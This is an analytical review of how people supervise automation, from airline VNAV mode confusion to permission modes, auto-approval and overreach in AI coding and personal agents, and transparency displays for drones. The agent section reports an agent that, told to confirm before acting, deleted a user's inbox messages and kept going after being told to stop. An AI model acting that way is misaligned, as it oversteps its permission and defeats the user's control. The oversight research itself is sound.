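With VNAV, pilots thought significantly less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, but their minds did not wander more. Whichever mode they were using, their minds wandered more often when things were going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers when pilots were on course to meet a restriction, compared with 7% when they were about to miss one. They made up 25% of answers when pilots were not operating the automation's controls and 2% when they were.

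These results cannot show that VNAV caused the change in thinking, because the pilots chose their own modes. A pilot struggling with the descent might have switched to a simpler mode because she was already absorbed in the task. The 24 answers for simpler modes could have come from as few as three people. The experiment also did not measure situation awareness, so it is unclear whether pilots who thought more about the flight knew more about it.

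Casner and Schooler point out that more reliable automation might give pilots more opportunity to think about something else. They suggest procedures that require active monitoring, or systems that occasionally give pilots a task to bring their attention back. In an earlier study by Casner, routine conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going restored the awareness they had lost by using advanced navigation equipment.

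### One control for one behaviour

Sherry and colleagues propose that each control should start only one behaviour, and that each behaviour should have its own display. Under their design, pilots would use separate knobs to choose whether the altitude and speed targets came from the flight plan or from their own settings. A new button, "DES PATH", would only tell the aircraft to join and follow the ideal path once it was close enough. Until then, pilots would use flight level change or vertical speed to reach the path.

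Pilots already arm a similar mode when landing, which picks up a radio beam and follows it to the runway, and they could apply what they know about it to the new button. The design would also make it clearer how to resume a planned descent after a controller's instruction, because the computer would no longer select among several ways of getting back to the path.

In return, pilots would have to make more decisions. If the aircraft was too high to reach the path in time, the pilot would have to notice and correct this, with help from a display showing where the aircraft should meet the path. The design makes VNAV easier to understand partly by making it do less, and it can't prevent controllers from changing the plan.

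Sherry and colleagues describe a less drastic alternative, keeping the single VNAV button but adding a small screen that shows what it will do if the pilot presses it. They also recommend changing the labels on the main display, the only part of the redesign for which they report a test. In an earlier experiment led by Michael Feary, pilots performed better with VNAV when the display named the behaviour, such as a late descent returning to the path, instead of the method of control (p < 0.03). Sherry and colleagues don't say how large the improvement was, and they report no trial of the DES PATH button.

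### Newer cockpits and the same puzzle

The surveys describe cockpits of the 1980s and 1990s, and manufacturers have changed VNAV since then. Rogers (2020) writes in *VNAV Logic*, a newsletter article from the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, that the company's newer system for Gulfstream business jets has many changes that add functions while making VNAV more intuitive. This is the manufacturer's own description, with no test of whether pilots find the system easier to predict. Researchers have also kept working on the problem. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues evaluated a system that predicts the automation's future state and the aircraft's trajectory in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*.

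More recent evidence on pilots' knowledge is not encouraging. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 2015 or later) asked 202 airline pilots to explain why properly working automation had done something unexpected. In the VNAV case, the pilot had programmed the descent correctly, but the aircraft failed to meet the altitude restrictions. The researchers analysed 89 pilots' answers to this question and found that 21% gave only acceptable explanations and 61% gave no acceptable ones. In the easiest case, where an aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% gave only acceptable explanations.

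The researchers think VNAV was harder because pilots can't see the computer's calculations of whether the aircraft will meet a restriction. In the runway case, a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem as the autopilot and could easily see why the autopilot overshot.

Neither flying hours nor the source of their automation training predicted how well pilots explained the five cases, although the captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. The test may have made VNAV look somewhat harder to understand than it is, because pilots had to answer even if a case did not apply to the aircraft they flew. Explaining a case in writing is also a stricter test than using the mode safely, since a pilot may notice that the aircraft is too high and correct it without knowing why.

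Mauro and colleagues did not ask how often their pilots used VNAV. If the pilots used it for most descents, as the 747 pilots did in the simulator, many were regularly using a mode whose failures they could not explain.

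## Software agents: approving each action, setting rules or using auto mode

Airline pilots who used VNAV had to switch it on, but many people who work with an AI coding agent now start in an automatic mode by default. Their use of the mode is therefore even weaker evidence that they understand it than pilots' use of VNAV was. The best-documented example is Claude Code, an agent that edits files, runs commands and tests programs on a user's computer. Most of the figures on how people supervise it come from Anthropic, which makes and sells it.

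Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent might read twenty files, change three, install software, run the tests and upload the result. She can approve each step, write rules in advance, leave the decisions to an automated check, or turn the checks off.

### What each setting leaves to the user

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes the main settings.

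| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files | Most edits, commands and network access, one at a time |
| Accept edits | Also changes files in the project folder | Most other commands |
| Plan | Investigates and writes a plan | Whether the plan is good enough to start editing |
| Auto | Whatever an automated check lets through | The task, and any question the agent brings back |
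| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The task |

Auto mode leaves less to the agent in Claude Code than it did in the surveillance game, where the agent chose what to search for and where. A Claude Code user still sets the goal, and a second AI model can block the agent's actions. In the five-role scheme for AI agents, a user in Manual is an approver with unusually many actions to approve, while a user who bypasses permissions is close to an observer.

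Users can add standing rules to any of these modes. A rule can allow a kind of action, forbid it or require a prompt. Rules that forbid an action apply even when the user has bypassed permissions, and rules that require a prompt still apply in auto mode.

Anthropic explains that the program enforces rules, while instructions to the agent only influence what the model tries to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told a different agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She probably thought she had chosen something like Manual, but she had only given the agent an instruction.

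### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision varied with experience in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

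Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users resemble the rescue-robot operators who learned to hold back, and their greater use of autonomy reflects a better understanding of the agent.

Habit could produce the same rise. Someone who is tired of prompts can turn them off without learning anything about the agent, and a run of good luck will make the decision seem wise. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one session out of 1,000, about 47% of people with 750 sessions will never have seen one.

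The users with 750 sessions were also unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who start that many sessions may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 800 cautious people and 200 bold people sign up. The cautious people auto-approve 10% of their sessions and the bold ones 60%, so the average is 20%. If 20 of the cautious people and 30 of the bold ones reach 750 sessions, the average among those 50 is 40%, although nobody's habits have changed. Anthropic could test this by following the same people over time, but it reports only averages at each level of experience.

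The interruptions make pure inattention less likely, since people who interrupt must be watching at least some of the time. But not every interruption is a correction. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

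The Decoder, a technology news site, took the same data to mean that experienced users don't step in much more often. Both readings are fair, because the rate of interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without one.

The move to auto-approval probably does not explain the whole increase. If it did, and shares of sessions roughly matched shares of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. Anthropic mentions another likely cause, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

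Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring understanding. It used a model to read about 400,000 sessions and rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Experts got more work out of each message, typically setting off 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

Much of that gap came from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for factors such as the kind of work and the user's occupation, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That is about 41% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

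The ratings also measure knowledge of the task, not of the agent. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, even if she has never written a program and doesn't know what the agent does in auto mode. Neither study asked users to predict what the agent would do next, so neither can show whether the people who gave it the most freedom understood it best.

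### Approving by habit

Users who approve every action may hardly read the commands, although this mode seems to demand the most understanding because they have to judge each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts about individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company concludes that many people click through action prompts by reflex.

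Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not establish this. If only 2% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

Rejecting a plan also differs somewhat from rejecting an action. A user who rejects a plan stays in plan mode and tells the agent what to change, so the 39% must include many ordinary revisions. People who ask for a plan may also be the ones who most want to discuss the work.

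Even so, the contrast fits how people divide the work with the agent. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A shop's programmer will have an opinion about a plan to make customers create an account before paying, but not about a command to list the contents of a folder, and after thirty of those commands she may not notice that the next one deletes the folder.

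Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers were therefore a poor backup, catching about 5% of what auto mode missed.

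Anthropic built auto mode, sells the product and commissioned this test, so its choices about what to test and report deserve scrutiny. It does not explain how it selected the dangerous commands, and a check will do well on the kinds of command its designers had in mind. It also does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which matters because a useless check that blocked every command would also catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

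The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for either effect to reverse easily, but programmers could catch dangerous commands in their own work at quite a different rate.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could be a selection effect, if people who clicked quickly also saw more prompts. But a lack of understanding is an unlikely cause. Testers had probably stopped looking, since someone who could recognise a destructive command at the start of the session would hardly have forgotten how by the fiftieth prompt.

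Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The company also found that auto mode users on business plans completed about 25% more code changes, but the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it.

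Many users had already found their own ways to avoid prompts. In June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Some of the rules were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Someone who writes this rule to stop prompts about one harmless script may have no idea how much she has permitted. (Auto mode ignores rules this broad.)

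### When auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode began as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving each action and skipping the checks. On 14 August 2026, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode had that day become the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan.

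Vonk, a Claude Code user, had moved all his work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the risk. But after auto mode became the default, he wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it."

Suppose 30 of 100 users understand auto mode. When it is off by default, 18 of these 30 switch it on, and so do 7 of the other 70. When it is on by default, 3 of the 30 switch it off, and so do 4 of the other 70.

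| | Auto is optional | Auto is the default |
|---|---|---|
| People using auto mode | 25 | 93 |
| Share of them who understand it | 72% | 29% |
| People using another mode | 75 | 7 |
| Share of them who understand auto mode | 16% | 43% |

In this example, using auto mode is a fairly good sign of understanding it when the mode is optional, but not when it is the default. People who leave the default are somewhat more likely to understand auto mode than those who stay, contrary to the claim about avoiding Auto. The numbers are invented, but some change of this kind is likely whenever people can enter a mode by doing nothing.

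People who had already set a different starting mode could keep it under the new default, though the program might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Others saw a one-time notice. Saying yes to the switch is a kind of choice, but people used to approving prompts may do it out of habit.

Someone who starts in another mode can also switch to auto mode while deciding something else. When the agent presents a plan, the first option normally both approves the plan and switches to auto mode. Prompts about individual commands can include a similar option. Players in the surveillance game changed the agent's mode in much the same way, by giving an order. A programmer who picks the first option because she likes the plan will be counted in the usage figures as having chosen auto mode.

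Users may also learn less about the agent in auto mode, which encourages it to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. In the February study, 35% of the stops the agent initiated were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which would have shown the user what the agent was considering. Anthropic has not reported how many of these stops auto mode removes or whether users miss them.

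The company warns that auto mode's automated check cannot guarantee safety, and it advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when those actions change important live systems. A programmer who works in auto mode all week but switches to Manual before having the agent change the customer database is following that advice. Her switch is better evidence of what she knows than all the hours she spent in auto mode before it.

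### Rules that people write for themselves

Standing rules seem to avoid both problems, because the user makes each decision once, before she is tired, and the program applies it every time. Yan's experiment tested whether such rules protect people without a software background, who increasingly use agents for email, travel and shopping.

The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

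- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let eight required actions through and asked the person about the other ten.
- 35 people first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

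People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, their rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the required actions under all three arrangements.

The rules failed to protect people mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

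They also said yes more often than people in the other groups did, for every one of the seven actions.

| Share of prompts approved | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
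| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. People with a "never" rule for private information got no prompt about private messages, so those counted in the last column were more permissive on average. But this can't explain all of the difference, because 60% of all overreach actions, prompted or not, still went ahead in the group with rules, well above 40% and 46%.

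Yan's data do not show why people with rules approved more. They might have felt protected by the rules and given each prompt less thought. Or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that their rule was working, when in fact it meant they had to judge the action themselves. Participants in all three groups rated their sense of control about equally high, including those with the weakest protection.

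"Ask" was a reasonable choice for people who did not know which actions would come up that day. Three of the four categories mixed useful actions with overreach, so "never" could have blocked something they needed. In the fourth, reading private information, both actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category, and 36 of the 70 actions went ahead.

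Participants did not always follow their own stated wishes, either. Before the simulated day, they had judged examples of the actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had said the agent should never take an action was later asked to approve it under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases the participant did.

Approving overreach is not always a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by what the task required. Most people in every group were happy for the agent to call the airport, and someone might decide on reflection that $12 travel insurance is a good idea. But even excluding the airport call, people with rules approved 61% of the prompts they saw, while people asked to approve each action approved 32%.

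The automated reviewer was better at spotting overreach than the result for its group suggests. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If it had refused all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped every overreach action, but also three of the 11 actions the task required. Auto mode in Claude Code is closer to this stricter arrangement, since it normally blocks actions it classifies as risky and leaves the agent to find another way.

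People asked to approve every action in Yan's study refused about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many ways, but some differences suggest when approval can work. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, more than a third of which concerned overreach. The testers reviewed computer commands, only one of which was dangerous. People are more likely to read a prompt if earlier ones have given them a reason to say no.

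The simulation lasted one short session and put no real money or messages at risk. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, to make up its numbers, so assignment was not fully random. But among the 94 participants randomised earlier, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points.

### Wanting a say over one action and not another

The rules in Yan's study covered broad categories, but how much control people want can depend on the particular action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

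The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but there the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify. The email reached another person and couldn't be taken back.

The students also rated how well they had understood what the agent would do before it acted. These ratings were lowest for the email but did not differ significantly between tasks, whereas how much the students wanted to approve the agent's actions differed greatly. The same person, understanding the same agent about equally well, would therefore probably choose different modes for different tasks. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review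 first.

The study had only one email task, so it can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it. The students also thought the agent had done the email less well than the other tasks. And they were only stating a preference, which is easier than reading every prompt. Yan's participants also mostly asked for prompts, but then approved two-thirds of the overreach.

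### Choosing after trying every mode

Some players of the surveillance game had avoided Auto because they didn't want to experiment with it when points were at stake. *HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) removed that obstacle in a study of an agent that turns scientific data into three-dimensional images. The 12 participants used a different mode for each of their first three tasks, then chose a mode for the fourth.

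In the fully autonomous mode, the agent worked with minimal intervention. In the half-automatic mode, the user could guide it. In the mixed mode, the agent also used earlier feedback and asked the user for help when it was uncertain. For the last task, seven people chose full autonomy, two chose the half-automatic mode and three chose the mixed mode.

This reverses the pattern in the surveillance game, where Priorities was the clear favourite. But the sample is very small. If all 12 had picked a mode at random, at least seven would have chosen full autonomy about 7% of the time. Mistakes were also easy to notice and undo, because they would usually be visible in the image and the user could return to an earlier step.

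| | Full autonomy | Half-automatic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization experts (3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scientists from other fields (4) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Novices (5) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Five of the seven experts and scientists chose full autonomy, compared with two of the five novices. We would expect this if knowledge made people more willing to give up control, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.56). Ai and colleagues tested how well people understood the images, and almost everyone did very well. They did not test how well people could predict what the agent would do.

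The researchers suggest that people who chose full autonomy valued efficiency and thought the agent could handle the task. Individual times lend this some support, since nine of the 12 people chose the mode in which they had been fastest or tied for fastest. People averaged 9.8 minutes with full autonomy, 11.7 with the half-automatic mode and 13.5 with the mixed one, but these differences were not statistically significant.

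Each person used each mode on a different task, and some tasks may have taken longer in any mode, so the match does not prove that people chose by speed. Two of the three people who chose the mixed mode had been slowest in it. One was an expert who had needed 24 minutes with it and 13 with full autonomy. The expert presumably wanted something other than speed, perhaps the chance to check the work, but the researchers do not report asking.

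## Displays that show what an autonomous mode will do

The people who chose among the visualization agent's modes had already tried each one. A drone operator in the middle of a search can rarely try each mode first. She could choose better if, before she handed over control, her screen showed what the drone would do. The US Army Research Laboratory has studied such displays under the name *agent transparency*. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define it as an interface's ability to help the operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

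### What, why and what next

Chen and colleagues sort the information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Suppose an operator orders a drone to search the east bank of a river for a missing walker.

| Level | What the operator learns | Display for the river search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Its state, goal and proposed actions | Battery at 70%; a dashed line on the map running north along the bank to a weir |
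| 2. Why | Its reasons and the limits it works within | A marker at the weir, where the walker's phone last made contact; a shaded no-fly area where the line bends |
| 3. What it predicts | The likely outcome and how uncertain it is | 80% to 90% of the bank searched in 20 minutes; wind at the weir unknown, and a strong headwind would cut the search short |

Each part of Endsley's scheme builds on the one before, but the display levels can be used separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the first and third. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) points out that nobody had tested this.

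A display can show some of this information with icons instead of text. In one design Chen and colleagues describe, a larger icon means a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more solid icon means it is better equipped for the job. If the agent sends a distant drone, the nearest drone's large, faint icon shows the operator that it could arrive sooner but lacks the right equipment.

Uncertainty is harder to display. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, but the odds of success go from 19:1 to 99:1. The evidence on how best to show such figures is mixed. Chen and colleagues lean towards ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, with training in how to read them.

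They also warn that a more transparent display should not always increase trust. If it shows that the drone's camera works poorly in fog, the operator should trust the drone less on a foggy day. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust.

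### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in an experiment published in 2016. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the design, and Bhaskara gives most of the results. Each participant played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, an agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A. Participants chose between the plans using messages about the situation and what they knew about the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. Plan A was the right choice in 63% of the scenarios.

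Each participant completed eight scenarios with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, by making a wedge or vehicle icon transparent and adding a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

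| | Basic plans | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Chose Plan A overall | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Chose the right plan overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The first two rows follow from Bhaskara's figures. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that Plan A was right in five of the eight scenarios with each display.

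Across the three displays, participants went from choosing the right plan about two-thirds of the time to six times out of seven, but they followed the agent's preference about equally often with each display. They accepted more of the good plans and fewer of the bad ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. A log of total use would therefore have shown almost no difference between the displays.

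Correct rejection is therefore a better sign of understanding than total use, since someone can accept all the good plans by accepting every plan. Comparing how often people accept good plans with how often they accept bad ones is more informative than counting correct rejections alone, because someone who rejects everything will also catch every bad plan without being able to tell them apart. With the basic display, participants accepted good plans 31 percentage points more often than bad ones. The gap grew to 54 points with reasons and 70 with uncertainty.

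The additional information did not significantly change response time or workload. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, even though they also rejected more of its mistakes. They may have trusted it more because the display warned them when to be careful.

The experiment still did not measure participants' mental models. A participant could have rejected Plan A because they saw fog mentioned on the screen, without knowing how the agent weighed fog against other factors. Of the five experiments Bhaskara reviewed, only one measured situation awareness and none measured the accuracy of people's mental models.

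Having only two plans also made rejection easier than it often is in practice, because anyone who rejected the wrong plan got the right one. Chen and colleagues list another possible outcome, in which the operator rightly overrules the machine but then makes a different mistake. Some novices did this in the tunnel experiment when they gave a stuck robot a waypoint that made things worse.

Researchers could apply the same measures to command modes. A correct rejection would be leaving Auto when it was about to do badly. To count these cases, researchers would need to know what Auto would have done, which a log of modes doesn't record. The agent in the surveillance game follows fixed rules, so they could calculate what it would have done next in Auto at any moment of a recorded round and compare that with the player's order.

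### When more information stops helping

In other experiments from the Army laboratory's programme, showing the agent's reasons also helped, but results differed on whether showing its uncertainty did. Stowers and colleagues separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty, which the 2016 experiment had not done. Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty again improved performance, mainly by increasing correct rejections, but this time did not significantly increase trust. In a study of a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, showing predictions improved situation awareness, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

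In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a short reason, such as dense fog in the area. This improvement disappeared when the display also showed when the fog was reported. The age of a report should matter to a convoy, but the researchers thought it made the situation more ambiguous for participants, who may not have known how much weight to give it.

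Newer experiments only partly support the 2016 result. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions, using software whose advice was right 80% of the time. A fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the score did not account for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so an attentive participant could catch the error.

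With the fuller display, participants accepted good advice more often (92% versus 88%). But they did not reject bad advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. In a second experiment, with 88 students, participants also accepted good advice more often with the fuller display, but the researchers conclude that it did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment. When they combined these results with their earlier experiments on the same task, however, the fuller display did improve accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

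On balance, the evidence therefore favours showing reasons, but operators won't necessarily use them to catch mistakes. Two differences may explain why Mercado's participants did. Their agent's preferred plan was wrong nearly twice as often, which gave them more reason to check it. Their display also named the doubtful fact, whereas Tatasciore's participants had to notice that a symbol was missing. A general confidence rating may be less useful than naming the doubtful fact. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used a similar vehicle task, found that showing the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy.

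Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants choose when to see the fuller display. In the first experiment, participants asked for it on 39% of missions, usually those they expected to be harder, and 12 of the 73 never asked for it. The choice did not make them more accurate, and they reported a higher workload than when the display was fixed. Designers who show the reasons only when an operator presses a "Why?" button should expect many operators not to press it.

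People can decide faster when a display gives them more information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task with one of three amounts of information. Those with the most detailed display took an average of 15.7 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 19.9 seconds for those with a medium amount, and reported a lower workload. The detailed display used simple symbols to show how the software had reached each score, which probably saved people from working it out themselves.

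The extra information improved their choices only when the software also recommended a vehicle, but the benefit was not significantly larger with recommendations than without them. This is therefore only weak evidence that reasons are useful mainly for judging somebody else's plan.

### Several drones explaining themselves at once

An operator with several drones may have to read several explanations while the drones keep moving. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recordings of simulated search missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight crowd workers with no drone experience watched one of five videos each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When a drone changed its behaviour, the screen displayed the reason. For example, it might show that a drone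 was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. 64% of the crowd workers understood what both drones were doing when the screen showed only a short label beside each drone, compared with 48% when it also showed a box with more detail. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend short explanations for this reason. The advice is plausible, since the most common complaint was that things happened too fast. But an average of about 16 people watched each video, so the difference comes to two or three people and could easily be chance.

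In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most of the crowd workers who watched it (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but they got only 23% of the questions about the state of the mission right, compared with 62.5% for those who watched a drone correctly report mist. Five of the seven experts also believed that the drone had found a person.

A viewer could know what the drone was doing and why, and still not know that the drone was wrong. The message "Tracking because a person was detected" clearly explains the drone's behaviour but adds no evidence that the person exists.

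Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment can't establish this, because every video included explanations. Some people may also have believed the drone's false sighting because they couldn't see the object clearly. Of 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the drones' camera pictures, 10 concerned the video with the false sighting. The experiment in which students judged photographs for hidden soldiers is better evidence that an explanation can increase unwarranted reliance, because some of the students received no explanation.

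When one drone reported something, most viewers checked its camera image or said they wanted to. When two drones reported something at once, only about 20% of the crowd workers said they had checked both. The researchers put the relevant camera images inside the detailed explanation box so that people could check a report without searching the screen. Some viewers looked there, but the researchers did not measure whether this helped them catch mistakes.

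A request for help was easier to notice. In the fifth video, a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Manual control" appeared when a drone had a mechanical failure. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

### A rescue robot's screen

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a working interface for rescue and inspection robots. It has four operating modes: Autonomous, Teleoperation, Manipulation (for using the robot's arm) and Safe. The colour scheme of the whole screen changes with the mode, so the operator doesn't have to look for a small label. The designers chose colours that colour-blind people can tell apart.

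During an autonomous mission, the operator can see the robot's planned path and its list of tasks, with the current task highlighted. She can pause or stop the mission, skip a task or return to the previous one. When the robot starts an action, the button for that action becomes a cancel button, so she can stop the action from the same place she would start it.

Manipulation has a separate colour because of earlier mode confusion. Operators had several times tried to move the arm with the gamepad while the gamepad was still set to drive the robot, which then bumped into its surroundings. Fabian and von Stryk do not report whether the new colour reduced these errors.

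Taking back control through this interface can be harder than pressing a button. To change the robot's behaviour in a way its current program doesn't support, the operator first has to halt the mission. The on-screen emergency stop sends its signal over an ordinary network, so the designers warn against relying on it in critical situations. The screen shows the state of the connection and the delay in each camera picture, which helps the operator judge how current her information is.

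Hector mostly shows information from the first of the Army laboratory's levels. Fabian and von Stryk don't describe any display that shows why the robot chose its path or how likely it is to succeed. Their team has used versions of the interface in robotics competitions since 2017 and has won several times. A German rescue robotics team also used it after a fire at a residential complex in Essen in 2022. Operators can use the interface under pressure, but nobody has compared it with another in a controlled test.

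### What a mode selector could show

Most of these displays explain a plan or an action after the machine has chosen it. An operator deciding whether to switch on Auto needs similar information about decisions the machine has not yet made. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, requires interfaces with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions," but it does not specify what operators should see when they do so.

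In the surveillance game, for example, a selector could show four things when the player points at the Auto button, then keep them up to date after the player switches to Auto.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine will decide | "Auto will choose the search area and whether to look for weapons" | The agent's current choices, highlighted briefly when one changes |
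| Its next action | A dashed line to the first target it would visit | A solid line to its current target |
| What would change its plan | "North-west leads by six unknown targets. At seven, the agent will go there" | The same count, updated as either aircraft identifies targets |
| How to take back control | "Any waypoint or search order will end Auto" | A "hold position" button that stays in one place |

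The third row would let players anticipate a change of direction without memorising the seven-target threshold, which most of the document's readers got wrong in the quiz.

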